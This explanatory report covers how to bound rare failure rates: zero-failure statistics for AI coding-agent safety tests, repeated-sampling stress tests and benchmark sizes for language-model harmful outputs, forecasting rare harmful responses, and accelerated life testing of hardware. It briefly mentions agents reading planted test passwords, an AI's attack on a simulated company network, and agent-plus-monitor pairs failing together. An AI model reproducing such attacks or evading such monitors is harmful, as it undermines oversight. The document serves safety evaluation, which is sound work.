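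After 2,000 clean runs, the company has a 2,000/52,000, or about 4 percent, chance of completing a month of 50,000 runs without a failure. After 300,000 clean runs, the chance is 86 percent. A company with good evidence from earlier versions could reasonably be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini insist that such prior beliefs need a scientific basis.

### When a few runs fail

The same reasoning works when some runs fail. The bound is then the failure rate at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing as few failures as were observed. When failures are rare, a larger number replaces the 3.

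| Failures seen | Number that replaces 3 | Upper bound after 2,000 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.15 percent | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 0.24 percent | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.31 percent | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 0.39 percent | 775,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.53 percent | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 17.0 | 0.85 percent | 1.7 million |

A tester should expect to need the lower rows. If the agent's true rate is 1 in 200,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 runs without a failure. A plan that allows for a few failures requires more runs but is less likely to reject a good system.

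The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose an agent fails 0.15 percent of the time, and its developer runs batches of 2,000 until one has no failures, then reports only that batch. Each batch has a 5 percent chance of having no failures, so the developer has a 40 percent chance of getting at least one such batch in ten.

### Runs that share a prompt or an environment

All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the 2,000 clean runs came from 20 prompts, each sampled 100 times. The bound of 0.15 percent still applies to the average failure rate on those 20 prompts. But the company wants to know the failure rate on the thousands of other tasks its staff will assign, and for that its sample is only 20 prompts.

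Kaur uses a standard correction called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt. The correlation ρ measures how alike runs of the same prompt are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different prompts) to 1 (always the same outcome). The effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 2,000 runs carry about as much information as 183 independent ones. The rule of three would then give a bound of 1.6 percent.

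Kaur calls this a rough guide and recommends a model in which each prompt has its own failure rate. With the same correlation, the beta-binomial, a common model of that kind, gives a bound of about 0.65 percent. That is lower by a factor of 2.5, but still more than four times the 0.15 percent that the company would get by ignoring the correlation. The company cannot estimate ρ from a clean test, because every run had the same outcome, so it would have to use similar tests in which some runs failed.

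Running every test on the same model is less of a problem than reusing the same prompt. Every copy of the model is identical, unlike the airframes in a fleet, so the company doesn't have to worry that it tested an unusually strong copy, though the result applies only to the version tested.

A shared environment can affect every run at once. In AISI's July test, one misconfigured prompt affected a number of runs, and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. An error that makes failure impossible is harder to notice. If the company forgets to put the fake passwords in its test repository, the agent will never read them, and 300,000 clean runs will all result from that one error. Planting a few failures would show whether the set-up can record them.

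The judge, whether a person or a program, can also miss failures. If it catches only half of them, the zero-failure bound doubles to 6/*n*. False alarms matter too when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags one good run in 1,000 will produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 runs, so a person has to check each flagged run.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies these ideas to language models. The test is named after the accelerated stress tests used on electronics. Broadwater runs the same prompts many times at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's outputs are.

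Broadwater first calibrated the method on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B. The model failed 5.5 percent of the time at a temperature of 0, 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1.0. The failure rate rose steadily with temperature, as it should with a good stress variable, but it was only 1.4 times as high at 1.0 as at 0.

The main experiment used a new set of about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. Broadwater gave them to Gemma and three other models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

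This time, temperature made little difference to three of the models, including Gemma. GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell as the temperature rose, from about 8 percent at 0 to about 3 percent at 0.8.

The definition of failure helps explain the result for GPT-OSS-20B. Broadwater compared GPT-OSS-20B with Gemma at temperature 0 under three definitions of failure, using 9,000 answers from each model.

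| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4 percent | 1.3 percent | 4.3 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19.5 percent | 1.7 percent | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or an incoherent answer | 19.5 percent | 7.8 percent | 2.5 |

Incoherent answers accounted for 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS-20B's 7.8 percent failure rate. For the total to fall to 3 percent at the higher temperature, the rate of incoherent answers must have at least halved. Most of the drop therefore came from fewer incoherent answers, but a tester who looked only at the total might conclude that a higher temperature makes the model safer. Broadwater doesn't report how the model's rate of harmful content changed with temperature.

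The middle definition is strict because, under the judge's instructions, an answer to a harmful request is safe only if it explicitly refuses, so a harmless ethical discussion would fail. A company could reasonably choose any of the three definitions, but it should choose before it knows which model looks better.

Broadwater also scored three answers per prompt, as an ordinary benchmark might. Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, and Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences between models. Repeated sampling helps find prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails one time in 100 has a 97 percent chance of passing all of three samples, but only a 37 percent chance of passing all of 100.

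However, more samples should not change a model's average score much. Under the paper's scoring scheme, the results from 100 answers per prompt imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps between the short and long tests. The tests probably differed in some other way, perhaps in how the judge scored the answers, so the comparison does not show how much the extra samples contributed.

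To illustrate the risk in deployment, Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries. With the broadest definition of failure, this gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma and 7,800 for GPT-OSS-20B. Those figures apply to queries like the ones in the test. If only one customer request in 1,000 resembles them and the rest never cause a failure, the figures fall to about 20 and 8. Broadwater says the estimates depend on the conditions tested and that treating answers as independent may understate the uncertainty.

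### What a claim of improvement needs

Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one. This takes far more data than bounding one model's failure rate, because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is smaller than either.

Suppose the old model fails on 1 percent of prompts and the new one on 0.5 percent. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The chance is only 23 percent with AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, and 59 percent with the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined, which has 2,100 prompts.

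The table gives the number of independent prompts for three claims. The first two rows are Kaur's, and the figures in the last row for rates below 1 percent come from the same formula.

| Claim | Rate of 1 percent | Rate of 0.1 percent | Rate of 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below this figure (clean test, 95 percent confidence) | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds that the rate is half this figure, and not the full figure, have risen tenfold (clean test) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
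| The new model fails half as often as the old one (prompts for each model) | 3,679 | 37,000 | 371,000 |

Larger improvements take fewer prompts to detect. By the same formula, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent takes about 830 prompts for each model.

The second row uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result would be under two possible failure rates. A run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as probable if the true rate is 0.5 percent as it is if the rate is 1 percent. If the two rates were considered equally likely before the test, the chance of the higher one falls from 50 to about 7 percent. With rates of 0.05 and 0.1 percent, the same result lowers the chance of the higher one only to about 44 percent.

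Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and the arithmetic supports this for common failures. If the failure rate is either 0.5 or 1 percent, seeing only one failure in 520 prompts is evidence for the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five. But a reproducible failure also proves that the model can fail in that way, a possibility that no number of clean runs can rule out.

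Skilled testers can learn more from fewer trials if their methods distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign then raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85 percent of safe models, five failed campaigns in a row raise the odds less than ninefold. Testers can measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model known to be unsafe, but Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report the result.

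These numbers apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check this.

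### Failures too rare to count

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets than any in these tables. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long direct testing would take to produce one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The system's average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

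Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one at a time. The first six repairs cut its failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. Extending the trend, they estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it lowers the failure rate less.

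When two separately written programs, or an agent and a monitor, are used together, multiplying their failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if they fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 times, the product is one in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate versions failed together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, each program independently fails on a tenth of those, and neither fails on the rest. Each program still fails once in 1,000 times, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggests.

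Littlewood and Strigini also doubt that software engineers can avoid the counting problem by using a safety margin, as bridge engineers can. Software failures come from particular combinations of events, and usually no single stress makes them steadily more likely. Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software mainly as a way to help find faults.

These arguments do not rule out measuring more modest rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Butler and Finelli accept that a feasible test could show that a system meets even a very strict target if the system receives few inputs in service and testers can run it much faster than real time.

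AI agents are well suited to direct counting because testers can run many copies at once. If each run of the coding agent takes half an hour, 1,000 copies could complete 300,000 runs in about six days. Cost is often the tighter limit. At the $168 reported for GPT-6.2 Astra's attack on AISI's simulated company network, 300,000 runs would cost about $50 million. Testers can sometimes avoid this expense through amplification, which makes a rare failure common enough to measure. They then have to convert the result back to normal conditions. Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a failure, which would be too expensive at any plausible price per run.

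### The miles needed to prove a self-driving car safe

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

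One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were near the human rate, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20 percent. That would take the same fleet 400 years, and longer if the cars were safer.

The table shows what one could claim about a fleet after it drives various distances without a death. The first is the distance Google's cars had driven by 2015 without a fatal crash. The second is the distance in Kusano et al.'s study of Waymo cars without a human driver.

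| Miles without a death | Upper bound on deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 230 | 211 times as high |
| 7.1 million | 42 | 39 times as high |
| 100 million | 3.0 | 2.7 times as high |
| 275 million | 1.09 | Equal |
| 1 billion | 0.3 | About a quarter |

Less serious crashes are common enough to support statistical conclusions after far fewer miles than deaths require. Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles would not be enough for such conclusions about safety and reliability (Fortune, 2016), which is true for deaths. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have about 13 or 14 in 7.1 million miles. If a fleet had seven or fewer over that distance, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it crashed less often than human drivers. This assumes that the human rate comes from similar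 roads and that both counts use the same definition of a crash.

A developer whose fleet has driven a very large number of miles still has to decide which ones to count. Fleets receive new software as they drive, and 300 million miles spread evenly over ten versions gives only 30 million for the current one. With no deaths in those 30 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The developer can count the earlier miles only if it can show that the updates did not make the cars less safe, and deaths accumulate far too slowly to show that.

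## Converting failures under raised stress into a rate for normal use

A failure rate measured in a hot oven or at double the normal voltage applies only to those conditions. To convert it into a rate for normal use, engineers need an acceleration factor, which is how many times faster a failure mechanism runs in the test than in normal use. With a factor of 10, a part that fails after 500 hours on test would have lasted 5,000 hours in normal use, and the failure rate in normal use is a tenth of the rate on test.

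The conversion works only if the test produces the same failures as normal use, but sooner. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, calls this true acceleration. Each failure mechanism is likely to have its own acceleration factor, so engineers have to sort failures by mechanism before converting them. Suppose that 100,000 device-hours at high temperature produce ten corrosion failures and two cracked solder joints, and that the heat speeds up corrosion 50 times but cracking only 5 times. The test is then equivalent to 5 million hours of normal use for corrosion and 500,000 hours for cracking. Normal use would produce 2 corrosion failures and 4 cracked joints per million hours, so cracking would be more common than corrosion even though it caused fewer failures in the test.

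### Running the product more often

The simplest accelerated test leaves the stress unchanged and raises the rate of use. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, describe a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. A laboratory that runs 16 loads a day works at 14 times the normal rate, which cuts the median to about ten months. Some bearings fail well before the median, so even a few weeks of testing can be useful.

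The acceleration factor here is the ratio of the two rates of use. It is correct only if a bearing survives the same number of loads however quickly they come, a property engineers call reciprocity. A toaster that restarts before it has cooled gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, and may fail after fewer slices. But a fast test would overstate the life of some photocopier parts in an ordinary office, because they last for more copies when the machine prints faster.

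Where reciprocity fails, engineers can test at two or more rates, estimate a power *p* from the results, and raise the ratio of the test rate to the normal rate to that power. If *p* is 1, reciprocity holds. If *p* were 0.8 for the washing-machine bearing, running it at 14 times the normal rate would make it fail only 8.3 times as fast, and ten months of testing would represent about seven years of normal use instead of 12.

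Products can also deteriorate while nobody is using them. A washing machine stands idle for most of the week, and its bearing may rust. Suppose rust would destroy the bearing after eight years, however many loads it had done. The ten-month test includes only ten months of rusting, so engineers would see no sign of the problem and still predict a median life of 12 years. Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list ignoring idle time among the pitfalls of accelerated testing. Boeing's two-year fatigue test of the 777 had the same limitation, because it could include only two years of corrosion. A separate test of parts left idle in damp air would help to reveal this kind of damage.

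Running many copies of the coding agent at once also raises the rate of use. The agent does not wear out, but its surroundings change. A company that finishes its test in a few days learns nothing about the effects of changes that take months, such as updates to the outside software its code depends on.

Some products, such as computer servers, already run almost continuously. ReliaSoft's *Introduction to Accelerated Life Testing*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, points out that running these products more can't speed up their failures. Engineers have to raise the stress instead.

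### Raising the temperature

Heat speeds up many of the chemical processes that degrade electronics, adhesives and insulation. The Arrhenius relation, which the chemist Svante Arrhenius found by experiment in the late nineteenth century, gives the rate of a simple reaction:

*R* = *A* exp(−*E*/*kT*)

*R* is the reaction rate and *A* is a constant for the material. *E* is the activation energy, the minimum energy needed for the reaction, in electronvolts (eV). *T* is the temperature in kelvin, the Celsius temperature plus 273.15. Boltzmann's constant, *k*, converts temperature into energy and equals 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.

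There is a physical reason to expect this pattern. The molecules in a material have a range of energies, and only those with enough energy can react. Their share grows quickly as the material warms. If a part fails once the reaction has gone a certain distance, its life is inversely proportional to *R*. Dividing the rate at the test temperature, *T*₁, by the rate at the normal temperature, *T*₀, gives the acceleration factor:

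AF = exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*₀ − 1/*T*₁)]

The constant *A* cancels out, so the activation energy is the only unknown. NIST gives a typical range from 0.3 or 0.4 eV to 1.5 eV or more, depending on the mechanism and materials. Between 25 and 125 °C, increasing the activation energy from 0.5 to 1.0 eV increases the acceleration factor from 133 to 17,597.

Few products fail through one simple reaction. The relation can still work if a single slow step controls the process, but Escobar and Meeker call this a strong assumption that engineers usually cannot verify completely. If two reactions with different activation energies both contribute to failure, no single value of *E* describes both.

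A common rule of thumb assumes that the failure rate doubles with every 10 °C, so it doesn't require an activation energy. For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the rule is about right near 55 °C, where a 10 °C rise multiplies the rate by 2.1. Between 115 and 125 °C, the same rise multiplies it by only 1.7. From 55 to 125 °C, the rule gives a factor of 128, compared with 78 from the Arrhenius relation.

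### Raising the voltage or load

For voltage, pressure and mechanical load, engineers often use the inverse power law:

AF = (*V*₁/*V*₀)ⁿ

*V*₁ is the voltage or load in the test, *V*₀ is its level in normal use, and *n* is a positive number that engineers estimate from failures in tests at several levels. If *n* is 9, doubling the voltage shortens life by a factor of 2⁹, or 512.

Escobar and Meeker give a reason why the inverse power law might hold for electrical insulation. Insulation gradually loses its ability to withstand voltage, and it fails when its strength falls to the voltage applied. Suppose that its strength after time *t* is *S*/*t*^(1/*n*), where *S* varies from one specimen to another. The strength equals the applied voltage *V* when *t* = (*S*/*V*)ⁿ, so life follows the inverse power law. With *n* = 9, a specimen loses only 23 percent of its strength each time its age grows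 tenfold. Because the strength falls so slowly, a small increase in voltage greatly shortens the specimen's life.

This argument is not based on knowledge of what happens to the molecules in the insulation, as Escobar and Meeker acknowledge. Engineers use the law mainly because it has often fitted their data, so it is a weaker basis for extrapolation than the Arrhenius relation applied to a well-understood reaction.

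### Choosing the stress levels and dividing the units

Engineers plan a test around one failure mechanism at a time. They set the highest stress below the point where new mechanisms appear, which they can look for first with HALT. The lowest stress should be as close to normal use as possible while still producing enough failures in the time available. Engineers need at least two stress levels to estimate how life depends on stress, and a third to check the shape of that relation.

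Meeker and colleagues list testing an equal number of units at each stress level as another pitfall. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of failures. NIST notes that five failures among ten units provide more information than two among 1,000. Fewer units fail at low stress, so engineers need to test more units there.

The low-stress results also have more influence on the answer, because extrapolating to normal use is like extending a straight line drawn through two points. Put stress on a scale from 0 for normal use to 1 for the highest test level, with the lower test level at *x*. If *a* is the logarithm of the life at the lower level and *b* the logarithm at the highest, the line reaches normal use at

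(*a* − *xb*)/(1 − *x*)

When *x* is 0.5, this equals 2*a* − *b*, so an error in *a* has twice the effect of an equal error in *b*. If every unit runs until it fails, the estimate is most precise with 1/*x* times as many units at the lower level as at the highest, or twice as many here.

An example from Minitab, a maker of statistical software, agrees well with this formula. For a product that normally runs at 45 °C, the optimal plan tests 63 units at 85 °C, 4 at 105 °C and 33 at 125 °C, all until they fail. On the Arrhenius scale, 85 °C corresponds to an *x* of 0.56. The formula gives 1.8 units at 85 °C for each one at 125 °C, compared with 1.9 in the plan.

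If the test stops before every unit has failed, the lower stress level needs an even larger share of the units. ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Test Plans* describes a test of 40 mechanical components over 10,000 cycles. Each component has a 0.06 percent chance of failing in that time at the normal torque of 60 newton-metres, and nearly all would fail at 120, the highest torque allowed. The best two-level plan puts about 28 components at 95 newton-metres and 12 at 120, a ratio of 2.4, compared with 1.5 from the formula for tests that run until every unit fails.

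These plans are optimal only if the engineers have assumed the right relation between stress and life. ReliaSoft says that plans with more stress levels depend less on that assumption, and describes a three-level plan that divides the units 4:2:1 from the lowest stress to the highest. If an engineer doubts the assumed relation, the third level is worth a small loss of precision.

Escobar and Meeker report a test of an electronic device in which dividing the units unevenly among temperatures worked well. Of the 100 units tested at 40 °C, 10 failed, as did 9 of the 20 at 60 °C and 14 of the 15 at 80 °C. None of the 30 units tested at the normal temperature of 10 °C failed.

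### Fitting the results and extrapolating

In a worked example from NIST, components that normally operate at 25 °C ran at three higher temperatures for up to 1,000 hours. Failure analysis confirmed that all the failures had the same mechanism.

| Temperature | Components | Failures | Estimated median life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 100 | 5 | 3,500 hours |
| 105 °C | 50 | 35 | 610 hours |
| 125 °C | 25 | 24 | 200 hours |

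The example finds the median life at each temperature by fitting a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of life follows a bell curve. If heat only speeds up aging, the spread of that curve should be the same at every temperature. The three estimates are 0.91, 0.66 and 0.81, which are close enough given how few failures there were at 85 °C.

The engineer then plots the logarithm of the median life against 1/*kT*. If the Arrhenius relation holds, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the activation energy. The fitted slope is 0.81 eV, which implies an acceleration factor of about 3,700 between 25 and 125 °C. Extending the line to 25 °C gives a median life of about 507,000 hours, or 58 years. With the average spread of 0.74, about 1.4 percent of components would fail within 100,000 hours.

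NIST also fits the data by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed results, including the survivors, most probable. This raises the activation energy to 0.86 eV and the spread to 0.77. With these values, the median life is about 880,000 hours and 0.25 percent of components would fail within 100,000 hours. The two estimates of activation energy differ by 7 percent, but the predicted numbers of failures differ by a factor of more than five.

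The engineer should therefore report a range. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the activation energy has a standard error of 0.076 eV, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 1.01 eV. That interval corresponds to acceleration factors from about 1,100 to 20,000. NIST generally prefers maximum likelihood but warns that it can be unreliable with fewer than five or ten failures. Only five components failed at 85 °C, the temperature closest to normal use, so a longer test there would have been especially valuable.

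Even a wide confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in the data and assumes the chosen relation is correct. A statistical check in the example finds no significant departure from the Arrhenius relation. This is only mildly reassuring, because Escobar and Meeker warn that such data usually reveal only the most serious faults in a model and are little help in judging its accuracy near normal use.

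Engineers can see how much the assumed relation between stress and life matters by repeating the analysis with a different one. Escobar and Meeker describe this for a test of metal springs, in which the stress was the compression distance. If life followed a power law in that distance, 10 percent of the springs would fail by about 900 million cycles. If the logarithm of life instead fell linearly with distance, the figure would be 84 million. The data and the engineers' experience favoured the power law, but the data did not rule out the alternative, so a cautious designer would plan for the lower figure.

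### Generator insulation at five voltages

Escobar and Meeker report a test of a new insulation design for electrical generators that shows the inverse power law applied to real data. The insulation contained an organic binder, and as the binder degraded over time, the insulation could withstand less voltage. Normal use would expose it to 120 volts per millimetre of thickness. The engineers tested 15 specimens at each of five higher levels for 6,480 hours, about nine months.

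| Volts per millimetre | Specimens | Failures | First failure | Acceleration factor if *n* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 15 | 0 | None | 23 |
| 190 | 15 | 3 | 3,248 hours | 63 |
| 200 | 15 | 7 | 1,759 hours | 99 |
| 210 | 15 | 11 | 1,401 hours | 154 |
| 220 | 15 | 15 | 401 hours | 234 |

The number of failures rises steadily with voltage, and the fitted value of *n* is about 9. Each of the 15 specimens that survived at 170 volts per millimetre had therefore been through the equivalent of about 17 years of normal use. But the test would represent about eight and a half years if *n* were 7, which gives an acceleration factor of 11 at that level, or 34 years if *n* were 11, which gives a factor of 46.

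The engineers wanted to know when 1 percent and 5 percent of the insulation would fail in normal use, at 120 volts per millimetre. This is difficult to estimate from the test because all 36 failures happened at 190 or above. On the logarithmic scale that the power law uses, the distance from 190 down to 120 is about three times the distance from 190 up to 220. The survivors at 170 provide some information, since they make a very short life at that level unlikely. Testing more of the 75 specimens at 170 and 190, and fewer at 220, would probably have given a more precise estimate.

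### A semiconductor test with no failures

Semiconductor makers usually state failure rates per billion device-hours. At a rate of 100, about nine of 10,000 devices running continuously would fail in a year.

Suppose a manufacturer tests 231 devices for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and none fail. The devices will normally run at 55 °C, and the manufacturer assumes an activation energy of 0.7 eV. The calculation has four steps:

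1. The test provides 231 × 1,000 = 231,000 device-hours at 125 °C.
2. The two temperatures are 328.15 and 398.15 kelvin, so the acceleration factor is exp[(0.7/0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15)], or about 78.
3. Multiplying the device-hours by this factor gives about 17.9 million device-hours at 55 °C.
4. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound is 3 divided by 17.9 million, or about 167 failures per billion device-hours. For 60 percent confidence, NIST replaces the 3 with 0.916, which gives a bound of about 51.

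All the devices survived, so the test provides no estimate of the activation energy. The manufacturer has to take it from earlier work, and a different value changes the calculated rate for normal use considerably.

| Assumed activation energy | Acceleration factor | 60 percent upper bound | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 177 | 579 |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 95 | 311 |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 51 | 167 |
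| 0.8 eV | 145 | 27 | 90 |
| 0.9 eV | 269 | 15 | 48 |

Lowering the assumed energy from 0.7 to 0.5 eV raises the 60 percent bound from 51 to 177. To get back to 51, the manufacturer would have to test about 800 devices instead of 231. The bound therefore depends as much on the assumed energy as on the data. A podcast from Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, criticises simply assuming 0.7 and suggests asking an expert on the product's degradation or searching the published research. A manufacturer that still isn't sure should publish the bound for the lowest plausible energy.

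The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant as the devices age. Engineers can add up device-hours, treating 231 devices running for 1,000 hours as equivalent to 2,310 devices running for 100 hours, only if this assumption holds. A constant failure rate implies an exponential life distribution, which ReliaSoft describes as popular for its simplicity but rarely appropriate.

At a factor of 78, each device on test went through the equivalent of 8.9 years at 55 °C. With 95 percent confidence, no more than about 1.3 percent of devices would fail in that time. If the failure rate is constant, no more than about 2.9 percent would fail within 20 years. But if the devices wear out, and their failure rate grows with the square of their age, as many as 14 percent could fail within 20 years. The test ended too early to tell these cases apart.

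Few devices stay at exactly 55 °C, either, since stress in normal use usually varies (ReliaSoft, *Calculating Equivalent Acceleration Factors for Random Stresses*). A device that spends half its time at 35 °C and half at 75 °C has an average temperature of 55 °C. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, though, it ages 2.2 times as fast as one kept at 55 °C, because the hot periods speed up ageing more than the cool periods slow it. The 60 percent bound for this device would be about 111 instead of 51.

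Engineers disagree about how large an acceleration factor they can trust. R. A. Evans, quoted by Escobar and Meeker, thought factors of 10 were reasonable but much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". NIST describes routine checks on microchips with factors from several hundred to several thousand, which manufacturers know from previous testing. Evans's limit seems too strict for a mechanism that a manufacturer has studied at many temperatures and compared with field failures. It makes more sense for a new product with a borrowed activation energy. Capping the factor at 10 in the semiconductor example would raise the 60 percent bound from 51 to about 400 failures per billion device-hours.

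## Estimating rare language model failures from larger or amplified samples

Counting rare failures directly can take hundreds of thousands of runs, and testers of language models have no physical law for converting results from harsher conditions to normal ones. However, they can calculate the probability of any particular output. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer.

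Researchers use these probabilities in two ways to avoid counting failures directly. They can measure small risks on a few hundred queries and forecast the largest risk among many thousands. They can also use amplification, altering the model until it fails often and then estimating the normal model's failure rate from the altered model's.

### Forecasting from few queries to many

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour, because a single answer is little evidence of how risky a query is. Much of the risk in deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The highest probability tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger set contains more unusual ones.

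Jones and colleagues forecast this rise in three steps:

1. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. They take the ten highest scores, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
3. They extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

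Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some support for the straight line. The highest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a given value falls in a straight line as that value rises. Jones and colleagues expected this pattern partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training. The analogy is a weak argument by itself, so the main evidence for the line is how well it forecasts.

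The table gives an invented example, simplified to a line through two points.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 178 | 5.18 | −1.64 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | 3.89 | −1.36 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.29 to the score. At 100,000 queries, the worst query is forecast to succeed about 2 percent of the time, although no query in the test succeeded more than 0.1 percent of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the few scores that determine the line. If the worst of the 1,000 test queries had succeeded 0.2 percent of the time instead of 0.1 percent, the forecast would rise from 2 to almost 6 percent. Fitting the line to ten scores reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

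The worst single query is only part of the risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues used the same line to forecast this combined risk and found that it can be high even when no single query is very likely to produce a harmful answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries about each one. The researchers made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared these forecasts with the highest elicitation probabilities in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models.

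The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86 percent of the time. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time.

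Some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of those forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.15 powers of ten to 1.29.

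To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average, so this more realistic measure did not make the forecasts worse, at least for that model.

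All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small beta test. But attackers change their methods in response to the model, and customers find new uses for it, so the assumption will probably fail over time.

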